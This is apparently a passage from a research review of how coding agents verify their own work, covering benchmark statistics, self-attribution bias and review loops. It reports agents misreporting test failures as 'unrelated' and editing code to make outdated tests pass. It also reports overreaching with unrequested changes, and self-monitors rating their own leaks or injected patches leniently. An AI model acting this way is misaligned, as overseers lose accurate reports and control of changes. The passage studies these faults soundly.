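### What a clean result is worth

Only about half of the clean results in this study were right, mainly because two thirds of the drafts were wrong to begin with. The same check would give a more reassuring result on easier work. Let b be the share of changes that are correct before the check, s the share of correct changes that pass it, and d the detection rate. Then:

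share of passed changes that are correct = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − d))

At rates close to the averages above, an agent catches 61% of its faulty changes and passes 90% of its correct ones. If 30 of 100 changes are correct, the agent passes 27 of them and about 27 of the 70 faulty ones, so half of the changes it passes are correct. If 90 of the 100 are correct, it passes 81 of them and about 4 of the 10 faulty ones, so 95% of the changes it passes are correct.

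| Correct changes per 100 | Passed changes that are correct | Reported faults that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 93% |
| 50 | 70% | 86% |
| 70 | 84% | 72% |
| 90 | 95% | 40% |

The last column moves in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example of 1,000 changes in which most reports were wrong.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct changes to faulty ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a change is correct by s / (1 − d), here 0.90 / 0.39, or about 2.3. A check with a factor of 1 adds no information. The factor doesn't depend on how much of the work was faulty, so it can be used to compare studies with very different tasks.

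The detection rate varies with the model, and the factor was about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. If 90 of 100 changes are correct, lowering the factor from 2.3 to 1.8 reduces the share of passed changes that are correct only from 95% to 94%, so the share of work that is correct before the check usually matters more. A developer can estimate that share by counting how many of the agent's recent changes of the same kind later needed correction. A completed checklist is less trustworthy for kinds of tasks that the agent often gets wrong.

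### Chains of requests without outside checks

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when nobody catches the faults that agents miss. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. A model wrote each request's specification from tests that the project's developers had added. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting with the code it had left after the previous one. A grader ran the developers' tests after every request, but the agent never saw the tests or the results.

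Ten models completed an average of 51% of the chains, meaning that every hidden test passed at the end. Completion rates ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a single request that starts from sound code, the same models succeed about 95% of the time. If requests were independent, the probability of twenty successes in a row at that rate would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. This is close to the 39% of chains in which the agents never missed a request or broke an earlier test. In about another 12% of chains, the agents made at least one of these errors, but every hidden test passed at the end.

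Undetected faults also make later work fail. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the requests that followed a fault it hadn't noticed, but 5.6% of the same requests when Cuadron and Gupta gave it the developers' own code to start from. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base for the next request as code by people, so the failures weren't simply due to agents having written the code. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain of requests passed again later.

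Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, also found that agents rarely noticed their earlier errors, even when they kept one conversation throughout. Ten agents built 73 software features in two to ten stages, without being told whether the earlier stages worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents still had access to their history, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why they missed so much.

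Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal outside check. After each failed request except the last, they gave the agent the old specification again, told it that external verification had failed, and instructed it to fix the repository. The agent had one chance to do so before the next request. This raised average completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. But the extra round also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points.

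The message contained no clue about the fault, so the agents could in principle have made these repairs without it. They had the specification and the tools, but they treated the work as finished. In a separate test, starting a new conversation on the broken code without the message didn't help.

### Why agents' own tests add so little

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the results hardly distinguished good work from bad. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The odds of passing the hidden tests were therefore only about 4% higher after a passing run. Wang and colleagues report much the same from FeatureArc, where 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Even among stages where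 the agent's last test run had failed, 45.2% passed the hidden tests.

One cause is that the agent bases its code and its test on the same misreading, as in the session-length example. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanations or tests.

Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which this kind of problem was likely, because the agent had started from sound code and its tests had covered every acceptance criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or an incomplete implementation caused 24.3%. The first author inspected the first failing expectation in 60 of these stages. In 34 of them, the agent had received a specification that explicitly stated the right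 result. An agent in this position can truthfully tick a checklist item such as "every requirement has a test". Stages in which the tests covered every criterion passed more often than those in which the tests covered only some (54.9% compared with 42.1%), but nearly half of them still failed.

Tests can also be too narrow even when the agent has understood the request. In one BOBA-Bench chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function. Each decorator registered the function as a command. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to let all three work together on one function. GPT-5.6 saw from the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them and tested them in combination. All 41 application tests it could see passed, but two of the decorators no longer worked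 alone, which the earlier request had required. Such regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain, and most broke something the agent itself had built.

Many agent-written tests would also miss a fault in the behavior they cover. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures this with mutation scores, the share of planted faults that a set of tests catches. For most of the agents, 88% to 96% of the tests were valid, but mutation scores were only 38% to 56%. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that reimplemented existing tools such as make, which builds software from its source code. All the agents' tests passed, but their version of make could at first build little more than a simple C program. When the researchers tried it on real software, they found so many missing features that adding them took about another week.

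Agents may write some of these tests to see what the code does rather than to prove that it works. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the agents' test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a condition. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new tests changed the number of tasks solved by at most 13 out of 500 for any of four models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The models date from late 2025, but the result agrees with the newer studies. A checklist item that only asks for more tests is unlikely to improve the work much.

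A failing test should be more informative, since error signals in the terminal study were usually right, but agents often dismiss failures. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or existed before it. The agent had confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. A checklist could require agents to do that run and include its output.

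Checking whether a test failed before a change doesn't show whether the test or the code is wrong. In another BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 saw two failing tests and confirmed that they had also failed before its change. It then altered the code to make them pass, although the request didn't call for it. The tests were out of date, and the alteration broke correct behavior from two earlier requests.

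### Judging code that an author has submitted

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether a model could provide the missing outside check. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. It judged each one in a fresh session, without knowing which model had written the code, and could run the code and write tests before accepting or rejecting it.

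On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one in 19% of the pairs.

Some models were even worse at judging their own work. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The gap was only 4 or 5 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and Opus 5, and the other four models showed no clear difference. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, so they can't have been reacting to a label. A model may well misread the specification the same way twice. But the GPT models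 also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61% of the others'), so missed faults don't fully explain their results. They seem to have found their own solutions more convincing, whether or not those solutions were correct.

The factor from the base-rate calculation lets us compare these checks on the same scale. The self-test figures in the second row are calculated from the totals in FeatureArc.

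| Check | Source | Correct work that passed | Faulty work that passed | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check of a complete draft | Luo and colleagues | 90% | 39% | 2.3 |
| Last self-test of a stage | Wang and colleagues | 77% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Review by Claude Opus 5.5 | Cuadron and Gupta | 92% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Review by GPT-5.6 | Cuadron and Gupta | 58% | 55% | 1.1 |
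| Review by GPT-6 Astra | Cuadron and Gupta | 42% | 40% | 1.0 |

### Why detection is 61% in one study and close to chance in another

The main difference is when measurement begins. Luo and colleagues start with the first complete draft, which may not run. In BOBA-Bench, each agent had already tested its code, fixed the faults it found and submitted the work as complete, so the wrong implementations had passed the agents' own checks.

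On average in the terminal study, the first check exposes faults in 61 of every 100 wrong drafts, and the agent repairs about 30 of those. About 70 solutions are still wrong, and in 39 of them the agent has seen no sign of a fault. An equally good check that was independent of the first would find faults in 24 of those 39. A similar check will probably find far fewer, because this kind of check has already failed to reveal them.

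The tasks also contribute to the difference. A command-line job often fails visibly, such as when a file is missing or a server doesn't respond, while a small error in a Python library may show up only for certain inputs. Some hidden tests in BOBA-Bench were also stricter than the written specification. A model that re-ran disputed failures attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests (17%) to the tests. If the share is similar in the review test, reviewers were right to accept some of the "wrong" code. But a perfect reviewer would still have rejected the remaining 83%, far more than any of the ten models did.

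Agents usually go through a self-review checklist after testing and repairing their work, which is closer to the situation in BOBA-Bench, so the 61% is too optimistic an estimate for most checklists. An item that repeats what the agent has just done, such as running its own tests again, will probably find little. Faults are more likely to turn up if the item makes the agent do something new, such as trying the program on real input.

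### Why a critic can help when its verdicts are near chance

In the 17-design study, a separate critic improved the work more reliably than self-checks did. That seems to conflict with these results, but the critic returned its findings to the author, while the reviewers in BOBA-Bench only had to accept or reject. An author can test a finding, such as the log line that MiniMax's pattern failed to match. A mistaken finding takes a few minutes to rule out, and a correct one shows the author where to start.

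Cuadron and Gupta measured the value of such details by adding the names of the failing tests to their message. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its missed faults after one message without the names and 46% when the message included them. Kimi K3 improved from 30% to 47%. Repeating the message without the names took about three rounds to reach the same rates. The names came from the hidden tests, so they always pointed to a real failure, which a critic's findings don't always do. Reviewers in BOBA-Bench seldom had such reliable evidence, as their own tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of the pairs.

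Even a verdict that carries no information can help if it leads the agent to recheck its work and the agent rarely breaks work that was correct. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct submissions had failed, and the work still passed after about 98% of these unnecessary repair rounds. False alarms on a tenth of correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but false alarms on half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the real alarms.

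Suppose 10 of 100 submissions are faulty and a reviewer rejects half of all submissions at random. It sends back 5 faulty submissions and 45 correct ones. At the rates for GPT-5.6, which kept its original conversation, the author would repair about 1.5 of the faulty submissions and break about 0.6 of the correct ones. The net gain would be only about 0.9 submissions, and 45 rounds of revision would be wasted. The gain would be larger if more of the work were faulty, which may be why even the false rejections in the 17-design study raised scores on difficult tasks.

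A bare rejection can also add more faults than it repairs. When each repair happened in a new conversation, GPT-6.1 repaired only 13% of the faults it had missed after one bare message, and it broke a passing test in about 4% of the unnecessary rounds. The same reviewer would then lead to about 0.6 repairs and 1.9 new faults. A bare rejection is therefore riskier when most of the work is already correct and the author no longer has the history of how it was made. In that situation, a reviewer should have to supply an input that makes the program fail before it can send the work back.

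## Why agents judge their own work leniently

An agent may approve its own faulty work for at least three reasons. First, a model tends to judge an edit more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, as it did for the agent that treated a session length in milliseconds as seconds. Second, that conversation also contains the agent's reasoning about seconds, a test that passed and the agent's statement that the bug is fixed, all of which can anchor the verdict. Third, the model may have misunderstood the code, in which case it may well misunderstand it again in any other conversation.

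A fresh session removes some of these causes but not others:

| Cause of leniency | Effect of a fresh session with the same model |
|---|---|
| The conversation presents the work as the model's own | Removes it, if the work arrives in a message from the user |
| The history anchors the model's judgement | Removes it, along with anything useful in the history |
| The model shares the misunderstanding that produced the fault | Leaves it in place, unless the misunderstanding came from the old conversation or from chance |

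### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the first cause by showing models the same piece of work in different parts of a conversation and asking for a rating. They compared three formats:

- Baseline: the work arrives in a user message at the start of a new conversation.
- Previous turn: the work stands in one of the model's own earlier replies (an assistant turn), and the user then asks for a rating.
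- Same turn: the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

The four main datasets covered coding and tool use:

- patches for SWE-bench issues, which the models rated for correctness and the projects' own tests graded
- patches that the models wrote after a prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in material an agent reads, in this case code comments that called for insecure code
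- 200 prepared situations on a computer, half of them phishing or scam emails
- simulated company email, in which an assistant that faces replacement can leak confidential documents

The ten models came out in 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each showed the bias in some settings but not in others.

On the correctness task, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one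 reply. The paper's text attributes these results to Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of its chart attributes them to GPT-5.

AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of correct ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would have stayed the same if they had all risen by the same amount.

In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection when the conversation presented the patch as their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

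A shared misunderstanding can't explain these differences, because the same model rated the same work each time. The 0.99 in the baseline suggests that the model could recognise nearly all its faulty patches. That is far better than the reviewers did in BOBA-Bench, probably because the models had not yet tested these patches.

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written an insecure patch themselves, told them that another model had written it, or said nothing about its origin. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Asking an agent to review its code as if a colleague had written it may therefore be a poor substitute for moving the code to a new conversation, though the study didn't test that instruction. Authorship labels may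 matter more in other tasks, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias a judge in either direction.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the security risk of its code didn't consistently shrink the bias. The researchers tested only short exchanges, so the bias could be larger or smaller in an agent run with hundreds of steps. In the computer-use tests, they also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, which may have removed some of the least lenient responses.

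### Why fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

A self-monitor is a model that rates its own actions so that the harness can decide whether to allow them. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples produced by people or other models, because such a set is easy to label once and reuse. To imitate self-monitoring, they can insert each example into the conversation as though the model had produced it.

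Tests that present another model's work as the rater's own can miss the bias almost entirely. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patches this way, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. It dropped to 0.89 and 0.92 only when the rater had written the patches itself. Across pairs of models, the bias was concentrated where author and rater were the same. The rater seems to recognise something in its own work that inserted patches lack.

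A developer might find that a model rates nearly every faulty patch in a fixed test set below 5, and so set the harness to block anything below 5. In use, the model rates its own faulty patches more generously, so more of them get through. The test could not reveal this because, although it used the same prompt and model, the faulty patches were written by someone else.

Prepared examples sometimes reveal this leniency. In the 200 computer situations, which were all prepared in advance, some models rated the risks lower when the action appeared to be their own. But in a test with prepared essays, only three of the ten models became more lenient on average, and one became stricter by 2.4 points. A developer who relied on the essay test could conclude that most models are harder on themselves than on others.

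A better test set consists of faults from the model's own recent work, in the format the harness will use. Developers might still keep the weaker format, partly to save money, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the provider has already stored, whereas a new conversation has to process the work again.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models may also fail to correct an error in their own reply that they would correct in somebody else's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing identical errors in the user's message and in the model's reply. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model explains at length why this is wrong. When the model's own reply starts with the same wrong answer, the model ends the reply without correcting it.

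Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of corrections that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after an error in the model's reply / success rate after the same error in the user's message)

On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time after a user's error but 42.7% of the time after its own, a blind spot of 57%. Its average blind spot across all three sets of problems was 41%, compared with an average of 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that answer without extended reasoning.

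Training seems to be the cause. Most examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot of the 14 models by 89% without any training. Tsui also got two small models to correct themselves more often by shifting their internal activity towards the pattern that a user's error produces. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school-level word problems from 2% to 26%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

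These figures don't apply directly to checklists, because the models could continue writing but nobody asked them to review anything. Asking a model to check its work may have some of the effect that "Wait" had.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show little or no blind spot on this test. Qwen3-14B recovered from errors planted in its own output in 84% of cases with reasoning turned on and 12% with it turned off. The leading models now reason this way, so the 64.5% figure is out of date for them.

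However, Tsui counts a recovery whenever the final answer is right, and a model can reach it without noticing the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on school-level problems, reasoning models from the R1 family reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the planted error uncorrected in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so much more often, in 43% of these problems and 82% of harder ones. Recovering without correcting the error doesn't help in code review, because a wrong line stays in the file until the agent finds and changes it.

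In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only replies that identified the wrong claim and rejected it. They planted a false step in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept 30 tasks per experiment in which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, which makes this test closer to a self-review than Tsui's. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a system memory. The table shows six of the 12 experiments.

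| Model and task | Error named when auditing its own reasoning (%) | Error named when an outside source repeated it, best of four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, arithmetic | 77 | 93 |

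Taking the best of four versions slightly inflates the figures in the second column, and the gain for gpt-oss-20B could be due to chance. Repeating the claim also makes it more prominent, so the researchers tried repeating it inside the model's own reasoning. That raised the rate for Qwen2.5 by only 7 points, much less than attributing the claim to the system memory did.

They also tested prompts meant to make Qwen2.5 more critical of its own work. Telling it that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%, and warning it that its arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate to zero. Asking it to restate and then verify each intermediate result raised the rate to 23%. A checklist item such as "assume you have made mistakes" may therefore achieve little unless the agent must also write out the specific claims it has to check.

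A model may not scrutinize a claim even when the claim is labeled as coming from outside the model. Qwen2.5 normally adopted a false claim from the system memory in at most 3% of cases, but adding one sentence that told it to treat the memory as true raised this to 70%. Similarly, telling a fresh reviewer that the code is "already verified" could undo much of the benefit of starting a new session.

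Chen and colleagues knew which claim to repeat because they had planted the error. A harness doesn't have that information, so it can only hand over the whole piece of work. The final answers also hardly improved, because the models often worked out the right answer silently in every condition.

Evidence from tool use suggests that some of the asymmetry remains in newer models. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models found errors in 968 conversations that involved software tools. The models identified users' errors reliably but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse when they had to deal with their own earlier mistakes than when they diagnosed someone else's conversation. Some of that gap may exist because they had to repair their own mistakes as well as detect them.

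### Cross-Context Review

The history of the work could make a model lenient even if nothing shows who wrote it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses research in which models became more confident in an answer after seeing that they had given it earlier, but also gave contrary advice more weight than a statistically ideal reasoner would. This fits the mixed record of self-correction, in which a model may stand by a wrong answer when left alone and give up a right one when challenged.

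Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a review works better without the history. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each received five planted errors, one of each of five types, for 150 in total. In one case, a function that counts business days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under four conditions:

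- a self-review in the session that produced the artifact
- a second self-review in that session, with the first one visible
- a review by a subagent that saw the original request and the artifact
- a review in a fresh session that saw only the artifact, which Song calls Cross-Context Review

The table gives the revised results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate.

| | Fresh session, artifact only (%) | Same session, one review (%) | Subagent with the request (%) | Same session, second review (%) |
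|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts or numbers detected | 48 | 50 | 41 | 40 |
| Contradictions detected | 37 | 35 | 31 | 31 |
| Mismatches with the intended environment detected | 13 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Passages likely to mislead the reader detected | 19 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| Omissions detected | 19 | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Precision | 32 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| F1 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 21.7 |

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the comments in one run of the single self-review also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these comments were the model's unedited output, and so excluded the run. In the revised analysis, the fresh session significantly beats only the second look in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over the single self-review could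 easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the subagent is just short of significance (p = 0.057).

Even the remaining result depends heavily on one run. The fresh session scored 18.5 F1 points higher than the second look in the first run and 2.5 points higher in the second, and the two were level in the third. Language may also have affected the scores, because reviews in the original session were in Korean, like the artifacts, while those in new sessions were in English. Models may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared their comments with a Korean list of errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

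The second review in the same session produced about as many comments per artifact as the first (5.5 compared with 5.6), but fewer of them matched a planted error. If an agent has already reviewed its work once, the next review is probably better done in a new session. The study gives no good reason to replace the first self-review with one in a new session.

The differences between types of error are small, and Song didn't test them for significance. The single self-review did best on errors where the work didn't suit its intended environment, and access to the history should help most with these. But the subagent, which was given the request, did worst on them, so the advantage may not be real.

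The errors were planted, so they did not come from mistaken reasoning by the model. The original session therefore probably contained little that would support them, and the model had no misunderstanding to repeat. Both the self-review and the fresh session could do worse on errors the model made itself.

Song's fresh session also removed two causes at once, the history and the signs of authorship. Separating them would require showing a reviewer the full history as another agent's work. The critics in the 17-design study come close to this, and seeing the author's trajectory made no consistent difference. Although these critics were different models from the authors, the result suggests that a history anchors a reviewer less when the reviewer doesn't take it for its own.

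### Misunderstandings that survive a fresh session

Tsui also tested small models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them, most likely because they lacked the knowledge to fix many of the others. Models with more knowledge might correct a larger share, but experiments with planted errors clearly exaggerate how much a fresh session helps.

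Researchers have also studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models' without good reason. Unlike self-attribution bias, which depends on where the text appears, self-preference can occur in a new conversation that doesn't name the author. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked for it in yes-or-no items similar to those on a checklist. Twelve models judged their own and each other's answers. In one test, they judged whether a program would pass a particular unit test, so each item had a definite right answer.

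The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed an item that a program it had written had failed, and divided this by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its high ratio reflects a small number of errors, mostly on its own work. On a second set of objective items, such as whether a text contained no commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly.

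GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the other models, so its remaining faults might be harder to see. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and it was zero in the easiest group. These results would be well explained by a model misunderstanding its program in the same way when it writes it and when it judges it. For example, a model that believes its function returns 5 for a certain input will probably believe so again when it predicts whether the function passes a test with that input.

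Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook much ordinary uncertainty for self-preference. A model that votes for its own wrong answer may be guessing, just as a student who can't solve a problem is likely to choose badly between two proposed solutions. For each question a judge had got wrong, the researchers measured how strongly it favoured its own wrong answer over a better one, and how strongly it favoured another model's wrong answer over the same better one. They counted only the difference as self-preference.

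Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Some models still showed a clear self-preference. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference for its own. The judges were mostly models from 2024 or earlier. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise finds no detectable preference among judges for their own model's text, using data from experiments on whether models favour text by other models.

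An agent may approve its own faulty work because it favours that work or because it lacks the knowledge to spot the fault, and a ticked checklist doesn't show which. Lack of knowledge is harder to fix, because hiding who wrote the work doesn't teach the reviewer what it doesn't know. In BOBA-Bench, the GPT models accepted more of their own wrong code than of other models' wrong code, even in fresh sessions that didn't name the author.

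A reviewer model from another developer is less likely to share the agent's misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that judges favored outputs from models in their own family, so a review by a smaller model from the same family may not be independent.

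Some faults can be found only with evidence from outside any model, and Song's paper contains an example. Claude helped write the paper, and two fresh sessions reviewed it before publication. The first found 15 errors, including two serious inconsistencies between the numbers in the summary and the tables. The second found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names, which the first had missed. The published version still credited Tsui with figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper. Song found this only later, when checking every citation against its source.

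To investigate which cause matters most, a developer can collect faults that an agent approved and someone later confirmed. The same model can review each fault again in the original conversation and in a fresh session, and a model from another developer can review it too. Each review should be repeated several times to allow for chance. If the fresh session catches a fault that the original conversation keeps missing, the cause is probably the presentation or the history. If only the other model catches it, the cause is more likely a misunderstanding shared by both of the first model's sessions. If all of them miss it, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as logging in to the application and timing how long the session lasts.

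## What happens after a review finds a fault

A finding improves the work only if the agent responds to it correctly. The agent has to read the finding, decide whether the fault is real, edit the work and retest it, and can make a mistake at each step.

Suppose the agent in the session-length example got the unit right and set the length to 1,800,000 milliseconds, or half an hour. A reviewer who assumes the setting is in seconds reports that sessions will last almost three weeks. If the agent accepts this and changes the value to 1,800, the application logs users out after 1.8 seconds. If it also changes the test to expect 1,800, the test passes.

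### Deciding whether a finding is real

Models tend to report more false faults when they are also asked for a repair in the same prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. With the first prompt, the models only had to judge whether the code met the requirement. With the second they also had to give an explanation, and with the third an explanation and a fix. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions with the first prompt, 59% with the second and more than 70% with the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 26% to 36%. In nearly half of all mistaken rejections, the model's stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. The models are no longer current and couldn't run the code, but a checklist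 item such as "find any problems and fix them" combines the same requests.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines developers' responses to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, often because they were wrong, redundant or out of scope. Some of the rejected comments may have been true, but an agent that acted on every comment would still have made many changes that the developers didn't want.

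Deciding whether a reported fault is real before trying to fix it can help. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles warnings from static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. The agent classifies each warning as real or false before attempting a repair. It classified 267 of 291 warnings correctly (92%), and most of its failures came from classification rather than repair.

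Even a correct finding may not lead to a repair. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers identified false claims in coding agents' reasoning and sent corrections just before the agents submitted their work. When an agent made the intended repair, the edit was usually small. The median revision differed from the original patch in 13 lines, while the original patches had changed a median of 101 lines. In about half of the 20 runs without the intended repair, the agent left the faulty code untouched. Three times, DeepSeek-V3.2 resubmitted its patch unchanged.

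### Imbue's experiment on overreach

An agent can also damage something else while addressing a finding. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test of this with three agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark based on real software projects. A writer attempted each task, a reviewer commented on the result, and a fixer addressed the comments. Each worked in a separate sandbox and conversation, so this was not self-review in the original session. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or Vet, Imbue's own review tool.

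The mean score did not change significantly, and more than 70% of the individual scores stayed the same. Some repairs clearly helped. In one task, the writer's patch passed 22 of 23 tests, and after reading the review, all four versions of the fixer got it to pass all 23. Other repairs corrected problems that the tests didn't cover, such as a program that repeated its setup on every call.

Imbue measured the harm separately by running Vet on 15 solutions that already passed every test. Vet reported issues in eight of them. Six findings were requests for more tests, and two were about logic errors or possible crashes. After the repairs, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed. With so few cases, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

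One of Imbue's examples shows how such damage happens. Claude Opus had fixed a bug in how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours. Vet flagged a need for more tests, and Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding of colour values, which nobody had asked for. An existing test then failed. Sonnet described the failure as "unrelated to our changes" and finished, although the test had passed before its edit.

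Imbue uses the term "overreach" for changes that go beyond what the review asked for. Agents also overreach in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, attributes 10.2% of episodes of misalignment between developer and agent to the agent doing more than it was asked. Sometimes the developer had only asked a question, and the agent took it as permission to change the code.

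Imbue then varied the length of the comments from Claude Code Review. The full comments had more than 6,000 characters and included detailed reasoning, while the summaries had fewer than 1,000.

| Fixer and type of comment | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus, summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet, full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 |

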